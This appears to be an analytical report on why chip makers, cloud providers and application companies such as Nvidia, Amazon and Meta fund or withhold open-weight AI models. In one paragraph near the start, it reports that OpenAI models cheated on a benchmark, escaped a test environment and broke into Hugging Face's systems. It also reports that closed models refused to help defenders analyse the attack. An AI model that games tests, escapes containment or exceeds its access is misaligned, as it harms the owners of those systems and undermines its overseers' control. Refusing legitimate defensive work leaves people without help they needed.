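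A separate passage defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The signers call it a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions. They don't say whether it is legitimate to train on a closed model's answers when the seller's terms forbid it, which is the case that model sellers care about most. Distillation is attractive to chip makers because it lowers the cost of producing a good free model, while the developer of the original model bears the cost of the research.

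### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The following Monday, July 27, Nvidia and more than 35 partners launched an organisation based on the security argument, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to develop and share open security tools for AI. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, although Axios reported that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter over the weekend. The alliance's later list of members includes Amazon and more than a hundred other organisations.

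An incident earlier that month had given the founders a good example. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

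The incident supports two of the letter's claims, since closed models caused the damage and an open one helped repair it. It also shows how a ban on Chinese models might have hurt an American defender. But the closed developers' safeguards caused the refusals, and a developer could fix that by giving verified security teams a less restricted version. That would not meet the alliance's other demand, that defenders be able to inspect the model and keep their data at home.

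Much of the alliance's work has little to do with weights. Nvidia contributed a framework that makes an agent's actions easier to test and audit, Microsoft contributed a system that uses several agents to search for exploitable bugs, and Hugging Face contributed a file format that prevents downloaded weights from running hidden code. A company could use most of these tools with a closed model. But the alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it opposes blanket restrictions on open frontier systems.

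### What Nvidia spends and publishes

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, which cites a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and *WIRED* interviews with Nvidia executives. The figure probably comes from the company's commitments to rent cloud computing. In its report for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) put those commitments at $29 billion, running into fiscal 2032, with at most $8 billion due in any one year. It said they support research on its open models and its self-driving software. If this is the same item, the $26 billion includes some spending on self-driving software but leaves out salaries and the use of Nvidia's own machines.

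Nvidia's main language models are called Nemotron. Nvidia (2025) announced the third generation in December 2025 in three sizes, with about 30 billion, 100 billion and 500 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The Decoder reported that when the middle model came out in 2026, it performed about as well as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, but worse than a Chinese Qwen model of similar size. Nvidia has since released newer versions, and it also publishes models for robots, climate research and protein folding. It had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face by September 2026.

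Along with Nemotron 3, Nvidia published three trillion tokens of training data and software for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. This is far more than most open-weight developers release. A company that only wanted cheap models to run on its chips would hardly need to do it, because Chinese developers already supply such models for free and Nvidia adapts its software to run them well. Verdict lists DeepSeek and Qwen models among those Nvidia has optimised.

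Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute's OLMo models, thinks Nvidia wants many companies to train and run their own models, so that no small group monopolises intelligence and many customers compete for chips. He makes this case in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. A company that gets data and training code as well as weights can make new models instead of only running somebody else's, which takes more chips and adds another buyer. Lambert contrasts this with Meta, which could take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic by flooding the market with one strong free model, without creating any new model developers.

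Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied research on deep learning, told *WIRED* that it was in the company's interest to make the ecosystem "diverse and strong everywhere", which fits the complementary-goods explanation. Kari Briski, who runs its generative AI software, gave a reason that doesn't depend on that explanation. She said that training large models also tests Nvidia's processors, storage and networks and helps it plan future hardware. Nvidia would therefore want to train some large models even if it kept them private, which lowers the extra cost of giving them away.

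Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reported that Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with eight AI companies, including Mistral and Cursor, to develop open models on its cloud service. A sponsor that supplies the machines may find it easier to organise such a project than equal partners who must first agree on how to value each other's contributions.

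### How little extra demand would pay for it

Spread evenly, $26 billion over five years is $5.2 billion a year, or about 1.1% of Nvidia's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. It is also about a fifth of Nvidia's research and development spending at the early 2026 rate of $6.3 billion a quarter (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so it would need about $6.9 billion in extra sales a year to cover the plan, an increase of 1.5%. In the previous section's condition, K is small compared with the profits at stake, and L is close to zero because Nvidia has almost no model revenue to give up.

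Such a low threshold makes the spending easy to justify, but nobody outside the company can check whether free models meet it. They may not currently increase the number of chips sold at all. In August 2026, Nvidia's executives forecast that demand would double in the next fiscal year while supply would allow sales to grow by about 70%, and they expected shortages until at least the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. Extra demand in a shortage raises the price instead of the quantity sold, as the earlier example with a fixed supply of compute showed. Nvidia did announce price increases, but it linked them to the rising cost of memory chips and still expected its margins to shrink slightly. The stronger argument for the spending is that it will bring in customers for the years after the shortage.

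Lambert is unsure that this will happen. Training is becoming more complex, and many companies prefer to adapt a finished open model to their own tasks, so fewer may want Nvidia's full recipe. He thinks open models will most likely do specialised, repetitive work on companies' private data while closed models keep the most valuable markets. He also expects open-source developers to depend increasingly on Nvidia's money, and says the strategy has to start paying for itself within a few years.

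Nvidia's change of leadership adds some doubt. Huang resigned in November 2026 after the board learned of personal conduct that broke company rules, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) quotes her promise that the company's ambition "will not change", but concludes that Nvidia has yet to show who will set its long-term direction. The cloud contracts already commit Nvidia to much of the spending.

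### The customers Nvidia undercuts

Nvidia has a lot to lose if free models ruin the companies that sell closed ones. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia estimates that it could earn revenue of $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell generation and $40 billion from the newer Vera Rubin, so OpenAI's commitments could be worth $300 billion to $480 billion over several years. It also expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers whose purchases it supports financially, for example through investments or guarantees.

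Nvidia could lose more than in Cournot's example, where the model seller spent only its profits on compute, because AI developers also spend their investors' money. Nvidia estimates that AI companies raised more than $400 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026 and that about 70% of such funding goes to compute. Investors might stop providing this funding if they came to believe that free models would keep prices low. If purchases by the developers that Nvidia supports fell by 10%, Nvidia would lose 2.5% of its sales, and its other customers would have to buy about 5% more to make up for that loss and cover the cost of the open-model plan.

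For now, the shortage protects Nvidia from cancelled orders, because if one developer cancels, another buyer will take the chips. On the August forecasts, total demand could come in 15% below expectations before Nvidia sold any fewer. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia therefore gains less from the extra demand open models create, but it also loses less if demand from closed models falls.

Nvidia may eventually lose some of its customers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all designing their own chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia therefore sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue, and Calcalist's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* describes the acquisition as a bet on the same idea. A developer that serves one family of models to hundreds of millions of people can afford to design a chip for it, but a hospital group or small cloud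 company that uses a dozen open models cannot, and will prefer hardware that runs all of them. Free models thus favour general-purpose chips by spreading demand over many models and buyers.

Nvidia also presents its models as tools to use alongside closed ones, rather than as replacements. When it launched Nemotron 3, it described customers sending hard problems to a frontier model and routine work to Nemotron. This division of work limits the harm to the companies that sell closed models, but it also limits Nvidia's gain. If Nvidia succeeds in bringing open models to the frontier, the goal of both the letter and the alliance, its conflict with the model sellers that buy its chips will get worse. Huang answered on the August call that he was happy "so long as models succeed", and that his one regret about the investments was not making more of them sooner.

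### What stays closed

Nvidia does not apply the letter's reasoning to its own layer. It doesn't publish its chip designs, and it keeps much of the source code private for CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its chips. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia officially supports it only on its own hardware. Developers have built AI tools around CUDA for almost two decades, so a company that switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retest its programs. On the August call, Huang attributed Nvidia's strong position in open models to CUDA, which he called "literally everywhere".

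Shapiro and Varian described the same strategy at Microsoft and Intel. This strategy fits poorly with the letter's argument about control, because a customer who fears dependence on one model provider has a similar reason to fear dependence on one chip provider. Open weights help a little, since anyone may run them on a competitor's hardware. But Nvidia trains its larger Nemotron models in a number format that it developed for its Blackwell chips, which gives users a reason to stay with Nvidia. The company has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips after the acquisition, which it expects to complete in the first half of 2027. That promise matters because the owner of the site where developers choose their models could easily steer those developers towards its own hardware.

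A free model tuned for another company's chips would be much less useful to Nvidia. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from China's Huawei, and suggests that Nvidia's own models are partly meant to counter this. This gives Nvidia a reason to fund its Nemotron models even though Chinese developers already offer good free ones.

### AMD and Intel

If the economics of complements alone explained support for free models, Nvidia's competitors should support them too. Neither AMD nor Intel was among the letter's 25 original signers. Intel later joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, but AMD is not on its member list. A missing signature is weak evidence of a company's views, and both companies might have had reasons to stay out of a campaign led by their largest rival.

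AMD and Intel appear to have interests similar to Nvidia's but much less reason to spend money on free models. AMD has published small language models called Instella, along with their training data and code, and Intel has released adapted versions of other developers' models. Neither has announced spending close to Nvidia's $26 billion. This is the free riding described in the earlier example, since both companies can use the models that Nvidia, Meta and the Chinese developers have already paid for.

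AMD is more open than Nvidia in software, where it is behind. Most of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is open source. AMD loses little by publishing software that few customers would choose over CUDA anyway, and it gains if outside programmers improve it. AMD also gains if they make it easier to move from one company's chips to another's, a change that would hurt Nvidia.

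## Why cloud platforms want free models, and why they hedge

A cloud company that resells a closed model has to share the customer's payment with the developer, but it keeps the whole payment when the model is free. Amazon, which already hosted other companies' free models, released a large one of its own, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. It is meant for programming and for agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

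### What a cloud earns from a model it gives away

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its service for renting models. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports a price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At those rates, the programmer's request in the Cursor example would cost 5.6 cents, compared with 24 cents with Claude. Fried notes that Amazon, unlike a company that only makes models, can give the weights away and still make money running them.

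Customers can also download the weights and rent whole servers to run them. Ergo's design makes renting likely. The model uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters (5%) for each token, which reduces computation, but the server must still hold the entire model in memory. The smallest official version is 626 GB, and AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) cites an estimate that it fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. A business that spends a few thousand dollars a month on AI could never keep such a server busy, but a cloud company can share it among many customers. A very large free model therefore brings clouds more business than a small one that runs on a laptop.

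Cloud providers also earn money from the data that models use. An agent can do little for a company until it can read the company's documents and databases, and a customer who keeps these with Amazon pays for storage and for each service that searches or processes them. In November 2026 Microsoft launched Microsoft IQ, a product that links agents to company data in Microsoft 365 and in Fabric, its data-analysis service, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026).

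A cloud company can earn this income without making the model itself. Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*), some of them Chinese. Amazon paid for Ergo even though it could have kept hosting models that others had paid for.

### Why Amazon built its own

Amazon (2026) says it made the decision because customers had asked for control over their AI, including the freedom to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried that there was a gap in the market for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". In *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, Millward (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said customers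 were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

Continuity matters to Amazon too. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions possible American restrictions on Chinese AI companies. If the government banned these companies' models, Bedrock would lose some of its best free models, and Ergo would give customers who had used them a reason to stay.

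Amazon's chips give it another motive, though Amazon doesn't put it this way. Nvidia's margins are high, so a cloud that runs models on Nvidia's chips passes much of its income to Nvidia. On Bedrock, Ergo runs on Trainium3, Amazon's own chip. Programmers who train models often depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software, but customers who only run a model have less reason to care which chip it uses. Herrera (2026) observes in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that these customers are also the most sensitive to price. A popular model that works well on Trainium could move a lot of demand away from Nvidia. In Spolsky's terms, Amazon is trying to make two of its complements, models and chips, cheaper at once.

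Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Amazon often makes its own versions of services it already offers from other companies. Supermarkets do the same with store brands. In his view, Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

### How good the free model is

A free model puts pressure on the price of a closed one only if buyers see the two as close substitutes. Amazon published test scores for Ergo and 12 other models, and the table shows five of the models on five of the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 are Chinese open-weight models, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed.

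| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 58.3 |

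Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the internal tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training, whereas public tests may leak into a model's training data. But Amazon also chose the internal tasks from its own businesses, and may have built a model that is particularly good at such work. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo scores 38 and Kimi 47 on the independent index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. KIberblick also points out that Amazon left the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of its comparison.

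The closed models' lead depends on the task. Ergo scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but succeeds about a third as often on Amazon's long tasks. DeSantis conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models".

Ergo's main selling point is cost. On AI SWE, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Amazon says Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, which fails less often. Dividing average cost by success rate gives about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo, $2.70 for Kimi and $16.50 for Opus. Opus therefore costs almost eight times as much as Ergo per solved task, provided a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the tokens. If a programmer has to spend ten minutes discovering that the work is wrong, much of the saving disappears.

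So Ergo puts pressure on the price of closed models mainly for routine programming. For long, difficult tasks, Anthropic and OpenAI can still charge much more, which suits a company that also makes money from Claude.

### Who else may sell Ergo

Free riding is an especially serious problem for a cloud company because a competitor that hosts the same model has no development costs to recover and can charge less.

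Amazon's licence for Ergo lets companies run the model internally, modify it and build it into their own products for free. But a company that sells access to models needs a separate written agreement with Amazon before offering Ergo if it and its affiliates have combined gross revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. All revenue counts, so a host with sales of $21 million needs Amazon's permission even if it would earn only $1,000 from Ergo. Microsoft and Google would need it too. A small host that does well with Ergo may eventually have to negotiate with Amazon, its largest competitor, to keep offering the model.

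Few open-weight developers set the limit this low. According to AI Founders, GLM 5.3 has a similar condition that starts at $10 billion in revenue, 500 times as high, and Nvidia's largest Nemotron model has no revenue limit.

This is an odd position for a company that signed the July letter on open weights together with Nvidia. The list of signers has grown to include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as AMD, Intel and specialist hosts such as CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI. They all endorsed the argument that open weights create competition among cloud providers as well as model developers. Four months later, Amazon released a model under a licence that limits this competition.

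Even so, six smaller hosts were selling access to Ergo by December 3, according to the price list in MapleHill Labs' *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Five charged the same as Bedrock for input and output, and the sixth, Inference.net, charged 10% less. If Amazon's price were far above the cost of running the model, a competitor would probably have undercut it by more. Either Amazon is content with a thin margin, or its own chips let it run Ergo for less than the others can. But two days is too short for competition to settle, and the large hosts that might drive prices down need Amazon's consent. It is not public whether any of them has obtained it.

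A price list does not show how much traffic each host handles, so the share of Ergo's business that Amazon loses to these companies is unknown. The market they are competing for is growing fast. The data company Databricks runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many models. Millward reports that the share of the gateway's tokens going to open-weight models rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. These figures cover only one company's customers, but they help explain why a cloud provider would want to protect its position in hosting.

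The licence raises Amazon's share of the profit from hosting Ergo (s in the earlier condition), but it also makes Ergo less of a commodity. Customers who choose open weights to avoid depending on one supplier may prefer a model that every large cloud can offer. AI Founders warns that if Amazon signs few large hosts, Ergo will be much like an ordinary Bedrock model with downloadable weights.

### Whether faster chips keep the customer

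Amazon can also keep customers by running Ergo better than anyone else. On Trainium3, the model produces more than 400 tokens per second, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of comparable models. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, reaches 2,200 tokens per second on a system in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a second chip, with a lot of fast built-in memory, generates the answer. If an agent's task requires writing 100,000 tokens, generating them would take a little over four minutes at the standard speed and 45 seconds at the higher one.

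For a programmer waiting for the result, or an agent that repeatedly writes and tests code, the extra speed could justify staying with Amazon. A company that processes documents overnight doesn't need it and can choose the cheapest host. In early December, Turbo was still in limited preview without a published price, and nobody had publicly tested how fast that version would run on Nvidia's chips.

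Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. The six outside hosts were running it within two days, which partly answered that question. Amazon helped them by publishing ready-made packages for vLLM and SGLang, the most popular programs for running open-weight models. It probably would not have done this if it had wanted to lock customers in by making the model hard to run elsewhere.

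Customers can leave a company that hosts an open model more easily than they can leave a closed model, because other hosts can run the same weights. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* also claims that a company which keeps its model, hosting and tools separate can switch to a different open model within minutes. But Together AI makes money from customers who switch to it, and a business would still have to test whether the new model works as well. Moving the same model to another host avoids most of that testing.

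The advantage of Amazon's chips doesn't depend on Ergo either. DeSantis promised to adapt other companies' models to the faster system, including those of Amazon's partners, and AI Founders reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud from 2027. If both happen, customers will be able to run other models on Amazon's faster system, and perhaps run Ergo on Amazon's chips outside its cloud. Amazon would still earn money either way, which suggests it cares more about the use of its hardware than about which model runs on it.

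Bedrock offers no way to process Ergo requests only within the European Union, so a European company whose contracts require this has to find another host or run the model itself, regardless of speed.

### What the clouds earn from Claude and ChatGPT

Amazon had far more money at stake in Anthropic than in its own model, Ergo, which it released 12 days after Anthropic went public. When trading began, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion.

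Amazon may end up with a larger stake in Anthropic. It holds notes that it can exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each, compared with an offering price of $83, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting them all would raise its stake to almost 24%, but it may convert only while it holds no more than 12%. Google's financing depends more directly on Anthropic's success because Google can make $30 billion of it conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

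Cloud providers also earn rent from sellers of closed models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $11 billion a year, and $121.3 billion with Google over a little more than seven years, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Amazon agreement covers chips as well as data centres, which makes Anthropic, a seller of closed models, one of the most important customers for Amazon's own chips.

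Finally, the clouds take a fee when customers buy Claude through them. According to Lichtenberg, these sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, and the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. A Claude request can be worth more to Amazon than a request to its own model, Ergo. If Amazon kept 23% of the price as a fee, the programmer's 24-cent request to Claude would bring in about as much as the 5.6 cents for Ergo. Amazon has to cover the cost of running Ergo from those 5.6 cents, while with Claude it collects rent from Anthropic on top of the fee. Ergo is profitable mainly with customers who would not have paid for Claude, or would have bought a cheap model from another cloud. While chips are scarce, even these customers may not make Ergo worthwhile, because a machine running Ergo can't run Claude at the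 same time.

In the earlier condition for release, lost resale fees and losses on the shares add to L, the profit that the sponsor gives up, and any cut in Anthropic's spending on compute reduces G. In the two-monopolist example, a compute seller with a 14.6% stake in the model seller would lose $162 if a free model wiped out the model seller's profit. At the same starting prices, its gain would shrink from $1,389 to $1,227, so the stake alone would not stop the release.

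Even a small fall in Anthropic's value could outweigh a lot of revenue from Ergo, because Anthropic's share price reflects profits that investors expect over many years. If Anthropic lost 1% of its value, Amazon's stake would lose $1.6 billion, which is what Amazon would take in from almost 29 billion Ergo requests like the programmer's. But Ergo probably does Anthropic little additional harm. Customers who wanted a cheap open-weight model could already choose Kimi or GLM, so most of the pressure on Claude's price already existed. Withholding Ergo would therefore have done little to protect Amazon's stake.

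Because Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also hosts free models, it does reasonably well whether closed or free models prevail. If customers keep using closed models for the most valuable work, Amazon earns rent, fees and gains on its shares. If they switch to free models, it sells the computing time to run them. Anthropic, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), calls the conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", since the clouds can see its commercial terms and might give their own models priority when capacity runs short. However, the clouds have little formal power over Anthropic. According to the filing, all of Amazon's and Google's shares belong to a non-voting class held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners.

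### Microsoft, Google and Alibaba

Microsoft has hedged mostly with closed models. It became OpenAI's main backer in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of it and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has since bought some of Anthropic's non-voting stock.

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft nevertheless presented seven models of its own, priced to compete with those of both partners. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2, a programming model, reaches 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Microsoft is adding the model to GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, where it can replace models that Microsoft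 would otherwise have to pay other companies to use.

Microsoft can get much of the benefit of a cheap complement without publishing any weights. Because it controls the application, it can send requests to its own model and keep the savings, and no competing cloud can host that model. But customers who want to run a model on their own hardware have to get one elsewhere.

Microsoft also uses models that others give away. 商傳媒 reports that Decision-1.1, a Microsoft model that makes automated decisions inside software, is built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and has more than 4,000 business customers. Google paid to develop Gemma, and one of its biggest cloud competitors now sells a product based on it.

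Google seems willing to accept this because it gives away much less than it keeps. Its strongest models, sold as Gemini, are closed and compete with Claude for business customers. Gemma models are small. The version that Microsoft used has 26 billion parameters, which take up about 13 GB when compressed to four bits each, so a good desktop computer can run it. Hosting fees are a weak explanation for Gemma because many users never need a cloud. A better explanation may be that Gemma costs Google little revenue and keeps the company in touch with developers who may later pay for Gemini.

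Alibaba fits the simple theory most closely. It publishes the weights of many Qwen models, including large ones, and charges for running them in its cloud. But when it introduced Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, it sold access without publishing the weights. The licence for the Qwen3 models it did publish lets any cloud host them without asking Alibaba, which is the opposite of Amazon's approach with Ergo. Alibaba therefore has to win hosting customers on price and service.

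## Why application companies want free models, and Meta's changes of course

For a company that sells an application, the model is an input it has to buy, build or get for free. Suppose a company charges a flat $40 a month for a coding tool, and a typical customer makes 100 requests like the one in the Cursor example. At Claude's prices, the company pays $24 for the model and keeps $16. It would keep only $4 if the model seller raised its price by half, and $34.40 if it used a model as cheap as Amazon's Ergo. Cursor has shifted much of this risk to its customers by charging them the model's list price, but when that price rises they may send fewer requests or cancel.

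A company that sells models can also compete with the applications that use them. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so Cursor buys its main input from two of its competitors. Suppose a request that Anthropic sells for 24 cents costs it 10 cents to run. Anthropic could charge Claude Code users 20 cents and still profit, while a rival that bought the request from Anthropic and charged the same price would lose 4 cents. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The squeeze is much less effective if the rival can switch to a good free model and pay little more than the cost of computing time.

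But free models also help an application company's competitors, including new ones that couldn't afford to train their own. The company gains only if it has something competitors can't download, such as its customers' data or, in Meta's case, billions of users.

Meta is unusual among application companies because it trains large models itself. It has changed its policy on releasing them, although advertising has remained its main business. If business interest explains openness, something else in Meta's situation must have changed.

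### The case for Llama

Meta released its first Llama models only to researchers in February 2023, then allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially from that July. Fortune (2024) calls the release of Llama 2 a crossroads for Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the time that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" because more developers could build with the technology. By July 2024, Llama 3 had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy.

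That month, Zuckerberg set out his reasons in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Meta did not make its money selling access to models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue or its ability to pay for research, whereas a closed developer would undercut both by releasing its model. In the earlier condition for when release pays, this means that L, the profit a sponsor gives up on its own model, was close to zero for Meta.

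Zuckerberg also expected that helping competitors would do Meta little harm. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his argument that AI would stay so competitive that releasing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best one.

His other commercial reasons concerned Meta's own supply of technology. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed platform. If Llama became a standard, outsiders would also make tools and improvements that Meta could use. Meta had already benefited in this way from publishing its designs for servers and data centres.

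Analysts also gave a less flattering reason. Meta had no cloud business through which to sell a model cheaply, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, so it needed partners such as Amazon and Google to host Llama, and openness made those partnerships easier.

### The turn to closed models

Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell well behind its rivals. Meta later admitted that it had boosted the published test scores with specialised versions that it never released, according to Fortune (2026). After the release, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. Another Fortune (2026) report dates Meta's turn away from open models to this deal.

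In a memo on July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg cited safety as the reason Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less. When an analyst asked about the memo on that day's earnings call, Zuckerberg replied that his thinking had not particularly changed, because Meta had always released some of its work and kept the rest.

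But he also gave a commercial reason. Some models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing these was "primarily helping competitors" (Meta, 2025). A year earlier he had played down that concern. The two statements are consistent if the concern depends on a model's size. A start-up can't run a very large model, so it can't help improve it, but a competitor with its own data centres can study it and use it. As models grow, the sponsor loses much of the benefit of openness, while most of the harm remains. This fits Jamison and Yu's estimates, in which openness attracted fewer additional developers to better models.

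Meta did not yet have much income from generative AI to protect. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said on the same call that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026.

Wang's group introduced its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, but did not release its weights. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), Meta said the model significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta used the model in its AI assistant and planned to add it to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta hoped to set the assistant apart from others with a "shopping mode".

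Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would later release open versions, once it had decided which parts to keep proprietary and checked that release would not create new safety risks. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. He argued that Meta should release the others because developers needed an American option and because Meta, which served consumers rather than governments and businesses, wanted its models to spread as widely as possible.

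In July 2026 Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through a paid interface, the Meta Model API. Meta now had a product that free copies of its models could undercut.

### The return to open weights

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

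Zuckerberg explained the decision in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Its central claim is that a balance of power makes AI safe. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business. He also argues that no single AI can serve everybody's values, so many people need powerful AI that serves their own. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

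PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, points out that these examples compare a world where one person has the technology with a world where everyone does, but leave out the case where everyone has some access and a few have far more. Meta's own plans could lead to such unequal access. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have free or affordable access, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports, but his essay also describes an auction that would set the price of computing power for those who pay.

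The argument is also weaker for attacks that are easier than defence. Zuckerberg concedes that there is little historical evidence on how likely biological misuse is, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That adjustment could affect only later releases, because Meta cannot recall weights it has already published.

Even if the argument is right, it does not require open weights. A company can give billions of people access to a closed model, and most of what the essay promises, including private personal agents, would come through Meta's own products. With open weights, people can also keep using a model if Meta changes it, raises the price or withdraws it. The essay argues separately for open weights, saying that open source prevents centralisation and that restricting it would be a mistake. But it commits Meta to releasing only "some" models and gives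 Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for each release.

Meta released the promised weights on October 15, more than nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta gave the model additional safety training before release and published it under a licence that lets many, but not all, developers use it for free.

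On October 12, three days before the weights came out, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models. Developers could use Muse Wonder only through the Meta Model API and Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, and only Muse Code subscribers could use the Full version. Meta was also comparing Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, so the model it gave away was not the newest in its own series.

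### Which explanations fit

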